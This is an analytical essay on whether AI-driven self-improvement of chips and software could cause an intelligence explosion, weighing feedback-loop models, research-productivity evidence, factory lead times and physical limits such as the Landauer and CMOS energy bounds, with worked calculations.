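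The structural obstacle he took most seriously was diminishing returns. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He expected better returns because small differences in human ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He noted that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing comparable. But Turing was helping to found a field, and chips are a mature technology in which a brilliant designer may have much less left to find.

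### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three ways AI could increase its own computing power. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

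"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" predicts that AI will automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data they need. Chip research should follow, since much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and experiments must be done physically. Factory work would come last. Each stage would add a feedback loop in which AI helps produce better AI, so an intelligence explosion could be driven by software alone, by software and chip research, or by all three.

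| Kind of explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a new model (months) | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Making a stock of new chips (many months) | about 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | All three | Building factories (years) | about 90% | 23 orders of magnitude |

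Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. For chips, the researchers estimate that each doubling of research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings in FLOP/s per dollar. They expect a lower figure if AI automates only the thinking, and an even lower one as chips approach their limits. The probabilities in the table don't account for regulation or conflict.

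The largest totals are the least certain. Davidson and colleagues call their paper on the limits a "rough research note". Its totals are 13, 19 and 24 orders of magnitude, each higher by one because they put the room for improvement in software at 13 instead of 12. Chip technology contributes six orders of magnitude, but only two of these come from the current type of chip.

Chip production contributes five orders of magnitude. The paper estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. It then supposes that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by about 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. If the baseline is all the energy people now use, about 20 terawatts, a 3,000-fold increase would take about a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. That may be physically possible, but it is hard to imagine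 people agreeing to it. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would raise the paper's total by another nine orders of magnitude.

### From possible to built soon

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also argues that physical limits are too distant to affect AI timelines. This is easy to accept. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years, a millionfold gain will take 46 to 52 years, longer than most AI forecasts cover. But it doesn't answer Dettmers, whose argument is about practical limits. Further improvement could become too expensive for anyone to fund while physics still allows a millionfold gain.

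To use all that room within five years, AI would have to speed up progress about tenfold. Faster thinking alone might not be enough. Suppose the first doubling in the halving series takes one year of design and one year of manufacturing, and AI shortens only the design. Eight doublings would then take 10 years instead of four, and twenty would take 22. Progress would settle at about one doubling a year, which is more than twice the recent rate but is steady exponential growth rather than an explosion.

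A defender of the fast view could reply that AI would also speed up manufacturing, and it probably would to some extent. The argument fails only if some part of the cycle can't keep getting faster. Ord thinks this is likely, and considers it very improbable that the time per generation can shrink towards zero.

Davidson and his co-authors largely accept the point about delays. They put the theoretical maximum for AI progress at about 100 times its recent speed, which would mean effective compute doubling roughly every day, but hardware could hardly keep up if a stock of new chips takes many months to make. In one scenario they find plausible, AI progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace for some time after AI begins to drive all three loops, and only later becomes extremely fast. They defend a high ceiling and eventual acceleration, which is compatible with a slow start.

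Engineers can know the Landauer limit, the least energy an ordinary computer could use, without knowing how to build a computer that approaches it. Four of the six orders of magnitude depend on a technology that is both far better than CMOS and affordable to manufacture. Solomonoff could point to transistors replacing vacuum tubes, and AI might find the next replacement sooner than people would, but past successes don't show that such a technology exists.

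The fast view is better supported for the remaining two orders of magnitude, because AI would not have to replace the silicon transistor to reach them. Forethought equates three orders of magnitude of effective compute with one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, so these two are worth about two-thirds of a jump.

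## The case that the remaining room can only be used slowly

Chips could be far from every physical limit and still improve slowly. People who expect slow progress cite the growing amount of research behind each improvement and the years it takes to build a chip factory. Toby Ord adds the mathematical point that a self-improvement loop can reach infinite capability in finite time only if the time for each turn of the loop shrinks towards zero. It is hard to see how that could happen when each turn involves manufacturing something.

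### Each doubling takes more research

From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research this took. They treat growth as a product of two things:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, so each researcher's productivity fell in proportion as the number of researchers rose. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version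 of the paper, gives the fall in productivity as about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace.

This weakens the fast view less than it seems to. The period contained about 21 doublings, so with an 18-fold rise, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If AI does the research on the chips it runs on, each doubling also doubles the research that the same budget buys, which far exceeds the 14% increase needed. In the series where the first doubling takes two years and the second takes one, the second would now take 1.14 years and the third about eight months. The number of doublings would still become infinite, after about 4.7 years instead of four.

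That calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which is probably wrong. A thousand copies of an AI researcher can test a thousand ideas at once, but some will duplicate each other's work and some experiments can't start until others finish. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI, accounts for this by assuming that the pace of progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.4, so speeding up chip research tenfold takes about 316 times as much labour. Extra spending doesn't buy a matching amount of extra labour, so the model lowers the exponent to 0.14 for spending, which means that ten times the spending speeds up progress by only 38%.

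With an exponent of 0.4 and *GATE*'s estimate of how fast chip research gets harder, each doubling in the series takes about 20% less time than the last, instead of 50% less. Eight doublings take a little over eight years, and the series reaches infinity after about ten years. On these numbers, crowding among researchers slows progress much more than the growing difficulty of the research does. But the 0.4 comes from work on the chess program Stockfish, which Epoch AI chose because it had by far the best data, and chip research may be easier or harder to divide among researchers.

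So AI labour could offset rising difficulty, but only in the part of the work that more thinking can speed up.

### Designs, processes and factories

NVIDIA announced Rubin in 2024, two years before releasing it, and its engineers must have started work even earlier. A new manufacturing process, the sequence of steps that turns a silicon wafer into chips, also takes years to develop. TSMC began volume production with its 5-nanometre process in 2020, 3-nanometre in 2022 and 2-nanometre in 2025, and research on each began long before the previous one was in use.

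According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. *GATE* uses a lower figure from a study of 635 factory projects between 1990 and 2020, where going from construction to production took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. A new factory may now cost tens of billions of dollars, as Fortune (2026) reports, and chip production can't keep up with demand.

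The slowest step is developing a new method of lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips now depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Researchers began working on EUV lithography in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it in mass production around 2019. Ord estimates that designing a successor would take decades.

Many of these steps run in parallel, but that speeds up product releases more than it speeds up a feedback loop in which AI running on one chip helps design the next. NVIDIA can release a new processor every year or two, even if each takes longer than that to design, because several teams work at once. If engineers finish designing a chip before its predecessor is on sale, though, AI running on the predecessor can't have helped design it. A new chip may come out every year while the benefit of each chip takes three or four years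 to reach the design of a later one.

AI might shorten the steps themselves, but *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that AGI would raise the growth rate of manufacturing by only 20–30%. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% a year to 16.8–18.2%, so output would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The writer spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, but calls the estimate a guess and is much less confident about what AGI could do than about how factories work now.

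AI companies can sometimes get more chips without waiting for new factories. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the most advanced chip packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic production (the processor silicon itself). The rest goes into phones, personal computers and other products, so AI could in principle use about eight times as much logic without any new logic factories. This would be a one-time gain, and it would first require far more memory and packaging.

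The wait also depends on the size of the order. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated that an order of about 100,000 processors would take months to years, because NVIDIA would have to book more capacity at TSMC. An order of about ten million would take three to five years, because TSMC would need new factories and its suppliers would have to build the machines for them. An order of a billion would also require more engineers, power stations and neon extraction plants.

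Money alone is unlikely to remove these delays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the hardware cost of the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster at nearly $10 billion. A thousand times as much computation would cost at least a thousand times as much, or about $10 trillion, and no investor is likely to commit that much before knowing whether it will pay off.

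The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless concludes that production limits are unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, as long as investment continues. One reason is that a single AI company may own 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips, so it can grow for a while by taking a larger share. The report considers it possible to train a model by 2030 using 100,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

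In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that expanding production alone could provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034. They say this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but they also think production could grow significantly.

The study's limit of 10³⁶ FLOP is very high. An H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so reaching the limit would take about 33 trillion of them running for a year, or roughly 4,000 for every person on Earth. *GATE* assumes by default that training an AI able to automate every task takes about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP. Effective FLOP include gains from software, which the model allows to become up to 10,000 times more efficient, so the physical requirement could fall to about 3 × 10³² FLOP, far below the limit. The study is therefore evidence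 against the most extreme growth in chip production, but not against AI capable enough to start improving its own hardware.

### Why the length of a step matters

Solomonoff and Moravec wrote their models as differential equations, in which every gain in speed feeds back immediately. Ord argues that this hides an important delay between one gain and the next. When a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker, the volume rises in steps, because each sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. Self-improvement loops also advance in steps, but theirs can last months or years.

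Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many turns.
- Capability passes every level if the turns continue forever.

If the times add up to infinity, only a finite number of turns, each adding a finite amount, fit in before any given date. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many turns fit in before that total has elapsed, and by the second condition capability passes every level.

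Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generation time falls from one year to a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity however much each turn improves the system. If the *n*th turn instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, there is a singularity even if the gain also shrinks, to 1/*n* at the *n*th turn.

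Any minimum length for a turn therefore rules out a singularity. It also changes how long a finite improvement takes. If no doubling in the halving series can take less than six months, the first takes two years, the second takes one year, and every later one takes six months. The first eight doublings then take 2 + 1 + 6 × ½ = 6 years. If the minimum is two years, they take 16 years.

| Shortest step allowed | Time for 8 doublings (256 times) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1 million times) |
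|---|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| 6 months | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 21 years |
| 2 years | 16 years | 40 years |

If steps have no minimum length, chips reach the estimated limit of CMOS and the Landauer limit within a week of each other. With a six-month minimum, the two are about six years apart, and with a two-year minimum, about 24 years. The distance to the physical limits therefore matters much more when steps have a minimum length.

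A six-month minimum for each turn may be too short, since no leading processor has recently gone from first design to production in close to that time. But a minimum length doesn't by itself make growth slow. Suppose every turn takes two years, but the first doubles performance, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16, the fourth by 256, and so on. The total gain passes a million within ten years. Ord points out that the doubling time can shrink towards zero in this way while the generation time stays fixed. For progress to be slow, each turn must also bring only a modest gain. That has usually been true of chips, although a new technology could bring a larger jump.

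Some self-improvement loops are much shorter than those that involve improving hardware. Ord estimates that improving a model's pre-training takes months, while improving the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) takes seconds. Rewriting the scaffold doesn't change the model itself, and Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of gains soon unless other parts of the system also improve.

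He thinks it plausible that growth would at first be exponential, at a pace set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a faster exponential and finally level off near a ceiling. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Growth rates measured over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because both of his conditions concern the whole sequence of turns of the loop.

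### Slowing down before the ceiling

In the halving series, chips improve at full speed until they hit a limit. *GATE* instead slows them down gradually. The model first works out how fast research would improve hardware if there were no limit, and then multiplies that rate by the share of the room that is left:

actual growth rate = unlimited growth rate × (orders of magnitude left ÷ orders of magnitude left at the start).

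Under the default assumptions, a dollar of hardware initially performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per year and can never perform more than 10²³, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement. Chips improve at 80% of the rate they would without this limit once they have gained one order of magnitude, and at 20% once they have gained four.

*GATE* puts the initial growth rate at 27.5% a year. If research kept growth at that rate before accounting for the slowdown near the ceiling, chips would take 29 years to cover half of the five orders of magnitude, compared with 21 years without the slowdown. Covering half of what remained would take another 29 years, and chips would never quite reach the ceiling. If AI made the rate before the slowdown ten times higher, each of these periods would be a tenth as long.

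Epoch AI assumed the gradual slowdown when building the model rather than deriving it as a result. The assumption is reasonable if engineers find the easy improvements first, but progress can also stop abruptly, as the rise in clock speeds did in the mid-2000s.

The ceiling is also generous. Epoch AI started from the energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS, then assumed that electricity would cost a tenth of what it does now and that a computation would cost little more than the electricity it uses. The limit is for 4-bit numbers, but the starting value is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. By the model's conversion, the switch to 4 bits accounts for more than one of the five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI acknowledges that other bottlenecks could stop progress sooner, and allows the ceiling to be a hundred times lower or higher.

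*GATE* models the supply of chips separately, with a cost that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. With the default settings, adding 10% of the existing stock per year costs about a third more than the chips' normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price.

Recent history suggests that the formula overstates how much fast growth raises costs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an estimate that NVIDIA's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. If the world's stock of AI chips grew that fast, the formula would put the cost at more than seven times normal, and chip prices have not risen nearly that much. AI companies may have avoided the extra cost by taking over existing factory capacity. If so, the formula could fit better when they need new factories.

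### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect accelerating self-improvement to make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the claim is extraordinary and that its defenders have to provide the evidence, but he doesn't claim that such an outcome is physically impossible.

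One of Thorstad's targets is a model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To justify it, Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, partly because of Moore's law, while research effort stayed roughly constant. If so, improvements must have been getting easier to find as the systems improved. Thorstad replies that research effort was far from constant, since Bloom and colleagues found that it rose 18-fold. This refutes Bostrom's reading of the history, but not every model of rapid growth, because the halving series still accelerates when each doubling takes 14% more research than the last.

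Thorstad also anticipates the reply that AIs would be better researchers than humans. In his view, ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problem, whoever is working on it. AI might find the remaining improvements faster, but they would still be harder to find than the earlier ones.

He also objects that improvements in hardware bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

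Whether progress looks steady or exponential partly depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that Elo ratings, the usual measure of skill in chess, are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating is also an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. This reply works less well for weather prediction, where people care about the accuracy of the forecast itself. Thorstad's objection means that a millionfold improvement in chips might bring a much smaller improvement in what AI can do, though it doesn't show that the hardware loop is slow.

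Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work almost instant but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate electricity. Thorstad accepts that AI may speed up all of these, but finds it implausible that every one of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

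Ord doubts that a singularity is achievable, but he warns that AI research running at ten times its human pace would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers as an explosion. Chips may not be able to improve that quickly. At ten times the recent rate, their energy efficiency would rise a hundredfold in less than two years. Few companies could build a factory in that time, so AI would need to find designs and processes that existing factories could adopt quickly.

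## How far today's chips are from the physical limits

The two main estimates are that chips can still improve by a factor of about 200 before reaching the limit for CMOS, and by a factor of more than a million before reaching the Landauer limit. Both come from short calculations that readers can repeat, but each depends on a few uncertain inputs.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer can't erase information without releasing heat. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a single particle in a cylinder. The cylinder stores a 1 if the particle is in the top half and a 0 if it is in the bottom half. Pushing a piston down to the middle erases the bit, because the particle is then in the bottom half wherever it started.

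The ideal gas law gives the least work this can take. A single particle in a volume *V* at temperature *T* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the volume slowly, at a constant temperature, therefore takes

work = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V*, from *V*/2 to *V*, = *kT* ln 2.

The particle has the same energy afterwards, so all of this work leaves the cylinder as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

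A colder chip would need less energy to erase each bit, but cooling it would use up the saving. The minimum, *kT* ln 2, is 75 times smaller at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would release 75 joules into a room at 300 kelvin for every joule it removed from a chip at 4 kelvin. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) makes the same argument about cooling a chip to reduce electrical noise.

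Condon and colleagues add that the heat of erasure isn't necessarily wasted. If the piston is pushed down slowly enough, letting it rise slowly again returns all the work put in. Energy is permanently lost only when a process releases more heat than the Landauer minimum, and in modern computers this excess is far larger than the minimum.

### How many bits an operation erases

To convert erasures into FLOP, Davidson and colleagues considered 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two of them and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. They added a little for intermediate steps and rounded to ten erasures. With 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is

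3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

They put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

A device that multiplied two numbers in a single physical step would need about ten erasures. Processors instead use many logic gates, most of which lose information. For example, when an AND gate outputs a 0, its inputs could have been any of three pairs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimates that ordinary processors discard as much as one bit per gate.

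*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* counts the gates in five common designs of integer multiplier. The 8-bit versions use 33 to 384 gates, and the 16-bit versions use 221 to 1,536. If each gate erases one bit per multiplication, the 8-bit limit falls to between 9 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, and the gap between today's chips and the limit narrows to between five and six orders of magnitude.

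The count of 33 gates looks too low. It corresponds to 168 transistors, whereas the 4-bit multiplier in Ho and colleagues' model needs 368. However, a floating-point multiplier can be smaller than an integer multiplier of the same length, because some of the bits encode exponents, which the circuit adds rather than multiplies.

Erasing information in separate gates can also take more energy than erasing it jointly. Suppose two bits are always equal, so together they hold one bit of information. Erasing them jointly releases a minimum of *kT* ln 2 of heat, but the minimum is twice that for two gates that each erase one bit. *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018) concludes that the energy needed for a computation generally depends on the exact circuit. Davidson's ten erasures are therefore a minimum for the operation, and the minimum for a machine built from ordinary gates would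 be well above that.

### The CMOS model, term by term

Ho and colleagues started from the parts of a CMOS chip. In their model, the energy of one operation is

*E* = (*Q* × *N*ₜ) + (*C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²).

The first bracket is the energy to switch one transistor times the number of switchings. The second is the energy to charge the wires, where *C* is the capacitance per metre of wire, *L* the average wire length, *N* the number of wires charged and *V* the supply voltage. The paper gives a range for each quantity, for a chip at the limit of the technology working with 4-bit numbers. The midpoints below are taken on a logarithmic scale.

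| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching (*Q*) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switchings per operation (*N*ₜ) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (*C*) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m |
| Wire length (*L*) | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation (*N*) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage (*V*) | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

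The number of switchings per operation comes from the 4-bit multiplier. The researchers reduced its 368 transistors to 300, since designers can usually save a few. For the low end, they assumed that about a tenth of the 300 switch per operation, which gives 30. For the high end, they assumed that nearly all 300 switch and that control circuits add ten times as many again. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, which suggests that overheads of this size are realistic.

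Wire capacitance is hard to reduce. It has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected no improvement for another 15 years. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals, and better insulation between wires could lower capacitance by a factor of four at most. The lowest capacitance in the model is a tenth of today's value, which the researchers call optimistic.

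At the midpoints, the two terms are almost equal:

- transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules
- wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 49 × 10⁻⁹ × 300 × 0.245² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

The two terms add up to about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The published result is about half that, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, because Ho and his co-authors drew thousands of random values from the ranges instead of using the midpoints. In most draws one term is much larger than the other, so the typical total energy is higher than the sum of the two midpoints.

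The estimate for 16-bit numbers assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a simple multiplier does. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, and the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, so its energy efficiency could improve by a factor of about 207.

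The standard deviation of the result is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. If every quantity is at the least favourable end of its range, the 16-bit limit is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which the H100 has already reached. If they are all at the most favourable end, chips could become about 45,000 times more efficient. Neither extreme is likely, but Dettmers' view that little room remains is still consistent with the model.

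The model also leaves out most of the energy used to move data, because it counts only wires about as long as those inside the arithmetic circuits. By the researchers' figures, reading one bit from a processor's external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 4-bit number would use as much energy as 100,000 operations at the CMOS limit. Unless memory improves too, a chip could come close to the limit only on work that uses each number a great many times after fetching it.

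### The gap for a 2026 processor

NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet for Rubin lists speeds at several precisions and assumes 1,800 watts per processor in one of its comparisons. The table compares the dense speeds, which don't depend on skipping zeros, with the CMOS limit for the same number of bits.

| Precision | Rubin's speed (FLOP/s) | Rubin's efficiency (FLOP/J) | CMOS limit (FLOP/J) | Room left |
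|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 times |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 times |
| 4-bit | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 times |

The 8-bit efficiency is almost exactly the 10¹³ FLOP/J that Davidson and colleagues used, so their gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude still holds if each FLOP requires ten bit erasures, as they assumed. If each gate erases one bit, the gap is again five to six orders of magnitude.

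The power figure is approximate. NVIDIA's product page describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin processors, which works out to 2,500 watts per processor, including its share of cooling, networks and other equipment. On that basis, energy efficiency at 4 bits could still improve by a factor of about 340, although some of the gain would have to come from that other equipment.

Comparing a chip's efficiency at one precision with the physical limit at another can greatly understate or overstate the room for improvement. Rubin's headline speed of 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second is for 4-bit numbers with zero-skipping, and corresponds to an efficiency of 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. Comparing that efficiency with the 16-bit limit would give a gap of only a factor of ten, while comparing Rubin's 16-bit efficiency with the 4-bit limit would give a factor of 2,100.

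Comparing chips at different precisions exaggerates progress in the same way. Rubin's headline figure is about 20 times the H100's efficiency with 16-bit numbers, but when both chips use 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient. SemiAnalysis similarly found that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's earlier GB200 with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, but only 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit numbers.

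Rubin's speeds also cast some doubt on the rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. At the same assumed power, the chip is about nine times faster at 4 bits than at 16, while under the rule it would be 16 times faster. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit limit would be four times higher and Rubin could still improve by a factor of about 530.

Even a 130-fold gain would matter a great deal for training AI. Condon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. With better software, *GATE*'s training requirement could fall to 3 × 10³² FLOP. Rubin processors running at full 16-bit speed on that much electricity each year would need about 77 years to perform this computation, and chips at the CMOS limit would need seven months. Ho and colleagues also calculated that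 chips at this limit could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year if they ran on all the energy the world used in 2021.

### Why real switches need far more than the Landauer energy

The probability that random thermal motion carries a switch over its energy barrier is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the barrier's height. If the barrier is *n* times the Landauer energy, this probability is 2⁻ⁿ. Cannell pointed out that a switch with *n* = 1 is therefore wrong half the time.

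If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip's transistors switch about 5 × 10²⁶ times a year in total. To keep the expected number of errors in that time below one, *n* has to be about 90. Error correction would allow a lower barrier but would need extra circuits. The midpoint in Ho's model, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, is 60 times the Landauer energy.

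The H100 uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each time a transistor switches, counting all the chip's power, including the power for wires and memory. This is roughly 17,000 times the Landauer energy, so the need for reliable switching explains only a small part of the energy today's chips use.

Erasing a bit quickly releases more heat than erasing it slowly, just as a fast-moving piston wastes work that a slow one would return. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) derives how much extra heat a fast erasure must release. This extra heat rises much more steeply for fast, error-free erasures, which practical computers need, than for very slow ones.

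Arranging gates to finish a computation faster can also waste more energy. Condon and colleagues compared two ways to check whether *n* random bits are all 1. A chain of gates takes about *n* steps, and the heat it wastes beyond the Landauer cost stays below a fixed amount however long the chain is. A branching tree of gates takes a number of steps proportional to log *n*, but the heat it wastes beyond the Landauer cost grows at least in proportion to *n*.

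A transistor in a CMOS chip stores energy as electric charge and loses that energy as heat when it switches. Physics requires a high energy barrier between a bit's two states, but it doesn't require the chip to throw away the stored energy. Reversible computing tries to recover that energy, and Ho and colleagues left it out of their model.

This explains most of the gap between their limit and Landauer's. For 4-bit numbers, Davidson's method gives about five erasures per operation and a limit of 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, which is 15,000 times the CMOS limit. Ho's model has 300 switchings per operation instead of five erasures, which is 60 times as many, and each switching uses 60 times the Landauer energy. The wires roughly double the total energy, and drawing random values instead of using midpoints doubles it again.

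A successor to CMOS that still threw away the energy in each switch would need a similar margin for reliability. If it used 33 to 384 gates for an 8-bit operation and its wires took no energy, it would be about 1,500 to 18,000 times as efficient as Rubin, a gain of three to four orders of magnitude. Probably only machines that recover most of the energy they store, or that multiply with far fewer erasures, could achieve the rest of the 6.5 orders of magnitude.

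### Voltage

Lowering the voltage looks like the easiest way to save energy. Reducing it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy used in the wires by a factor of 12.

In theory, a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, which is 2*kT* ln 2 divided by the charge of an electron. But the current through an ideal transistor changes only tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so at that voltage a transistor carries only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues think that correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved by the lower voltage.

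Practical circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, they run so slowly that the extra leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Some researchers put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to limit leakage and another 0.3 to drive enough current. The 2022 industry roadmap projected 0.6 volts by 2037, which would cut energy use by only about a quarter.

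Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy, but they are slower. For AI companies that is usually a bad trade. In August 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If a chip ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation, its owner would have to spend $270,000 on nine more chips to do the same work, and would save $2,700 on electricity. Companies will have reason to build the most efficient chips CMOS allows only if chips become much cheaper relative to power.

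### Heat

A chip's speed is its power multiplied by its energy efficiency (FLOP/J), and its power can't exceed the rate at which the cooling system removes heat. At Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s chip that Dettmers described would need about 500 kilowatts, so cooling would limit its speed long before any fundamental limit did. At the CMOS efficiency limit, it would need about two kilowatts, which is close to what Rubin uses now.

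Heat already keeps most of a processor's transistors idle at any moment. If all of the H100's transistors switched in every clock cycle, instead of a tenth of them, its power would rise to several thousand watts on a piece of silicon less than 3 centimetres across. Markov called this problem "dark silicon" and cited projections that 99% of a chip would soon have to stay switched off.

Better cooling has since allowed chips to use much more power. In its data sheet, NVIDIA assumes 700 watts for each processor in its older GH200 system and 1,800 for Rubin, whose large racks use only liquid cooling. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 with 16-bit numbers, and more of that gain comes from a 2.6-fold rise in power than from better efficiency.

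### Loose and tight limits

Markov sorts the limits on computing into five levels. The first level is fundamental and includes the Landauer limit and the speed of light. The other four are materials (such as the spacing of atoms), devices (such as leakage), circuits (such as cooling), and whole systems (such as how well many processors can share a task). He also asks how tight each limit is, meaning how closely real machines can approach it. Most fundamental limits are so loose that engineers reach limits at the other levels first.

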